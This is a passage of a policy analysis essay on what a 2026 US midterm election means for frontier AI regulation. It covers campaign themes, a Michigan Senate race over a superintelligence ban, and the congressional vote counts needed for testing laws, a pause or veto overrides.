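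National Democrats used the same theme. Hashim and colleagues found that in almost half of the key House races, the messages suggested by the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres, and often accused Republicans of backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Republicans used the theme too, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. Warnings about extinction were much rarer, although one campaign ad in Montana showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano giving one.

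Michigan's Senate race came closest to a contest over frontier AI itself. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence, and his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, wanted to slow AI development down. El-Sayed, whom *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) calls a "progressive firebrand", won. His victory shows that a Democrat can support a ban and win a state that Trump carried in 2024, at least in a very good year for the party, but it offers little evidence about whether the ban helped him. Neither major-party candidate shared Trump's support for faster AI development, so the race did not test how a ban would fare against acceleration.

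### Three readings of the result

Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, thinks the election may have decided the future of AI, though he does not think many people voted on the issue. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him towards the industry. AI companies may also soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028.

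*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which Gardner (2026) wrote with Jennifer Huddleston for the Cato Institute, also separates AI's influence on voters from the election's influence on AI policy. Who won can change what happens to an issue even if that issue moved few votes. Their colleague Londono expects a milder outcome than Hashim does, because a bill has to be modest for Trump to sign it.

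The two forecasts differ mainly over whether defeat will change Trump's mind. Londoño's looks more likely to be right for now, because the administration has barely changed its policy since the election. But even Hashim predicts only the second rung of the ladder, federal approval before release.

Newton worries less about the veto than about the Democrats' lack of an agreed plan. He thinks they have a strong mandate against data centres, billionaires who buy elections, and an industry that might take people's jobs or kill them. He compares their position with the campaign to regulate social media. From 2018 Congress spent about four years questioning executives and holding hearings, and the only result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. He argues that this was partly because legislators never agreed on what "safe" social media would be.

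A halt avoids part of this problem, because it is easier to tell whether a company has stopped training larger models than whether its models are safe. Newton and Rahm Emanuel both object that even a global pause would leave open what comes afterwards. Legislators would therefore still have to define safety eventually, but they would have more time to do it.

The new Democratic majority is also politically varied. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, sees "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the results. The party's new senators include El-Sayed and Adam Hamilton, who ran as a religious moderate and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Kansas since 1932. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split into several camps, including progressives who want moratoria and business-friendly members who prefer pacing AI to banning it. A party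 insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." They still think a superintelligence ban could now get serious consideration.

### The votes a bill needs

A bill needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate, because a minority can otherwise block them with a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. The ranges allow for the two Louisiana runoffs.

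| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes in the House and still pass a bill. Finding four Republican senators to vote for a testing law also looks feasible, since Hawley has sponsored such a bill and John Thune has been drafting another. Overriding a Trump veto would be much harder, because a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

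It is unrealistic to assume that every Democrat would vote for a halt. Only a few Democratic senators have publicly asked for a domestic pause, and supporters would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who voted no. If 16 of the 56 Democrats did so, supporters would need 20 Republicans to end a filibuster and 27, more than half of the Republicans in the Senate, to override a veto.

Democrats could get around the 60-vote rule. A simple majority of senators can abolish the filibuster, and bills about taxes and spending can sometimes avoid it. Either route might let Congress pass a pause without any Republican votes, but Trump could then veto it.

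A treaty with China would also need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, and only the president can negotiate one. If every Democrat agreed, it would again need 11 Republicans, but they would be much easier to find because they would be supporting Trump's agreement instead of defying him.

### What Democrats can do before 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Until then, as Franzen notes, Democrats can use their majorities to investigate, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees.

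Investigations may be the most useful of these to someone who wants a halt. Two days after the election, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Irwin and colleagues reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, partly because it could help others go faster. A congressional committee could subpoena that evidence and examine it in private. If it showed that AI was close to improving itself without human help, the case for a pause would be much stronger.

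Spending bills give Democrats some leverage over Trump, because parts of the government shut down if he vetoes them. They could attach a testing requirement to one. This is more likely to work for a small demand than a large one. Trump might accept mandatory testing to keep the government open, but he would probably risk a shutdown to stop a pause, and voters might blame the Democrats for the shutdown.

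The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees until he makes concessions, such as turning his voluntary review of frontier models into a compulsory one, but it cannot force him to appoint officials who want to slow AI down.

Democratic governors do not need Trump's signature to restrict data centres, so Hinojosa, Acton and Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won in Georgia, can start trying when they take office. Trump has less ground to object to such restrictions than to a state law on frontier models, because he said in his December 2025 order that the proposed federal override should spare state laws on data centres.

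Democrats could also pass a pause through the House knowing it would not become law. That would put every member on record and give the party's presidential candidate a promise to campaign on. It would be a risky way to win voters' trust, though, because Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge politicians by whether they managed to do anything about AI. Two years of hearings and failed bills would look much like the campaign against social media that Newton describes. A testing law would give Democrats something to show for their majority, but it would also let members who oppose a pause argue that Congress had already dealt with the danger.
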